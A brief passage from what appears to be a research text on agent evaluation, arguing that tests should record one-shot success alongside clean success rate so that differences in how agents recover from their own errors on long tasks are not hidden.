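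The clean test should also record which runs succeed without any error, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues do with one-shot success. In a long task, an agent that often makes mistakes and repairs them can have the same clean success rate as one that rarely makes any. Matching agents on that rate alone would hide the difference in recovery that the experiment is meant to measure.
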